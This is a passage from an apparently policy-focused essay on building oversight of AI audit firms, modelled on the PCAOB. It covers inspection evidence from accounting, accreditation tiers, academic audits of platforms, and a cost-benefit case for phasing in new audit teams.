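Somebody has to collect these measures and act on them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit public companies and writes standards for them. It inspects samples of their work every year for firms with more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years for most others. It can also fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The AI body would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

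In 2024, 39 per cent of the audits that the accounting inspectors reviewed had faults so serious that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. The figure was 20 per cent at the four largest firms. Inspectors choose many riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better than this. A weak audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But these are long-established firms with detailed standards, so a regulator should not assume that new AI audit firms will do better without inspection.

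Some evidence suggests that the inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

Inspection can also shrink the supply of auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had been worse than those that stayed, and their clients got better audits afterwards. Other accounting firms could take over those clients, but if two of only six competent AI auditors left, the remaining four might have no time for more work. An AI inspector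 should therefore begin by requiring weak firms to correct their methods, and exclude them at once only for dishonesty or serious incompetence.

The inspector also has to keep its plans secret. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the US securities regulator, partly because staff had used stolen information about upcoming inspections to improve old audit files. People often move between the board and the firms it inspects, and AI audit staff would probably do the same because there are so few of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry jobs. These would protect independence but also keep some qualified people away from work that needs them.

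Inspectors come from the same small pool as auditors, so inspection reduces the time available for deep audits. If it takes 10 per cent of that time and each remaining audit averts 45 per cent of a developer's preventable harm, the total harm averted is the same as if the body had used all the time for audits that avert 40.5 per cent each. Inspection is therefore worthwhile if audits would avert less than 40.5 per cent without it. The experience in Gujarat suggests that unchecked auditors can do much worse than that.

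### Adding auditors before adding developers

Accreditation can help new auditors enter the market by showing developers and regulators what those auditors are qualified to do. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialist subjects. A security firm could then qualify to check how a developer protects its weights without proving that it can assess biological risks. The test for each endorsement should include practical work, such as finding faults hidden in a prepared file. An exam about procedures would be easier to run but would probably qualify people who can write a convincing report but can't test a model.

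Academics can take on well-defined tests, especially those that need little confidential information. Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and recording how a platform's algorithms treat them. In a study they cite, TikTok said it showed certain accounts 34 per cent of their videos because the user had commented on similar ones, but these accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who accepted the platform's explanations would have missed this. Academics can also check some internal data if the law gives them access. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes EU rules adopted in July 2025 that let qualified researchers apply for non-public data from the largest platforms. A similar rule for AI developers would give an overseer a second source of evidence.

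Accounting firms can supply people much faster than specialist non-profits can. They know how to follow a decision through a company's records and check whether a required approval took place. They should work with specialists who can test the models, and the contract should let the specialists choose their own tests and publish any disagreement with the final report. Otherwise an accounting firm could hire one well-known AI researcher for a few days and use the researcher's name to make a review of documents look like a technical audit, although time records would show how little the researcher had worked on it.

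Hiring more auditors doesn't immediately justify auditing more developers. New teams need training and supervision from experienced people, who are usually leading the most important audits. In the original $5.4 million plan, the body audits three leading developers deeply and two followers lightly. Suppose extra money would pay for light audits of the other two followers, which would avert 9 units of harm. The three leaders account for 300 units of harm. If supervising the new teams reduced the share of that harm averted by auditing the leaders from 45 to 42 per cent, those audits would avert 9 fewer units and the body would gain nothing overall.

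The body should therefore let new teams practise first by repeating parts of finished audits and comparing their findings with the originals. It can extend coverage once these teams find most of the known faults without close supervision, developers grant the access the teams ask for, and re-checks of the leaders' audits find no more missed faults than before. It should then add one or two developers and re-check their audits more often than those of other developers. If the results worsen, it should stop adding developers and return the experienced auditors to the leaders.
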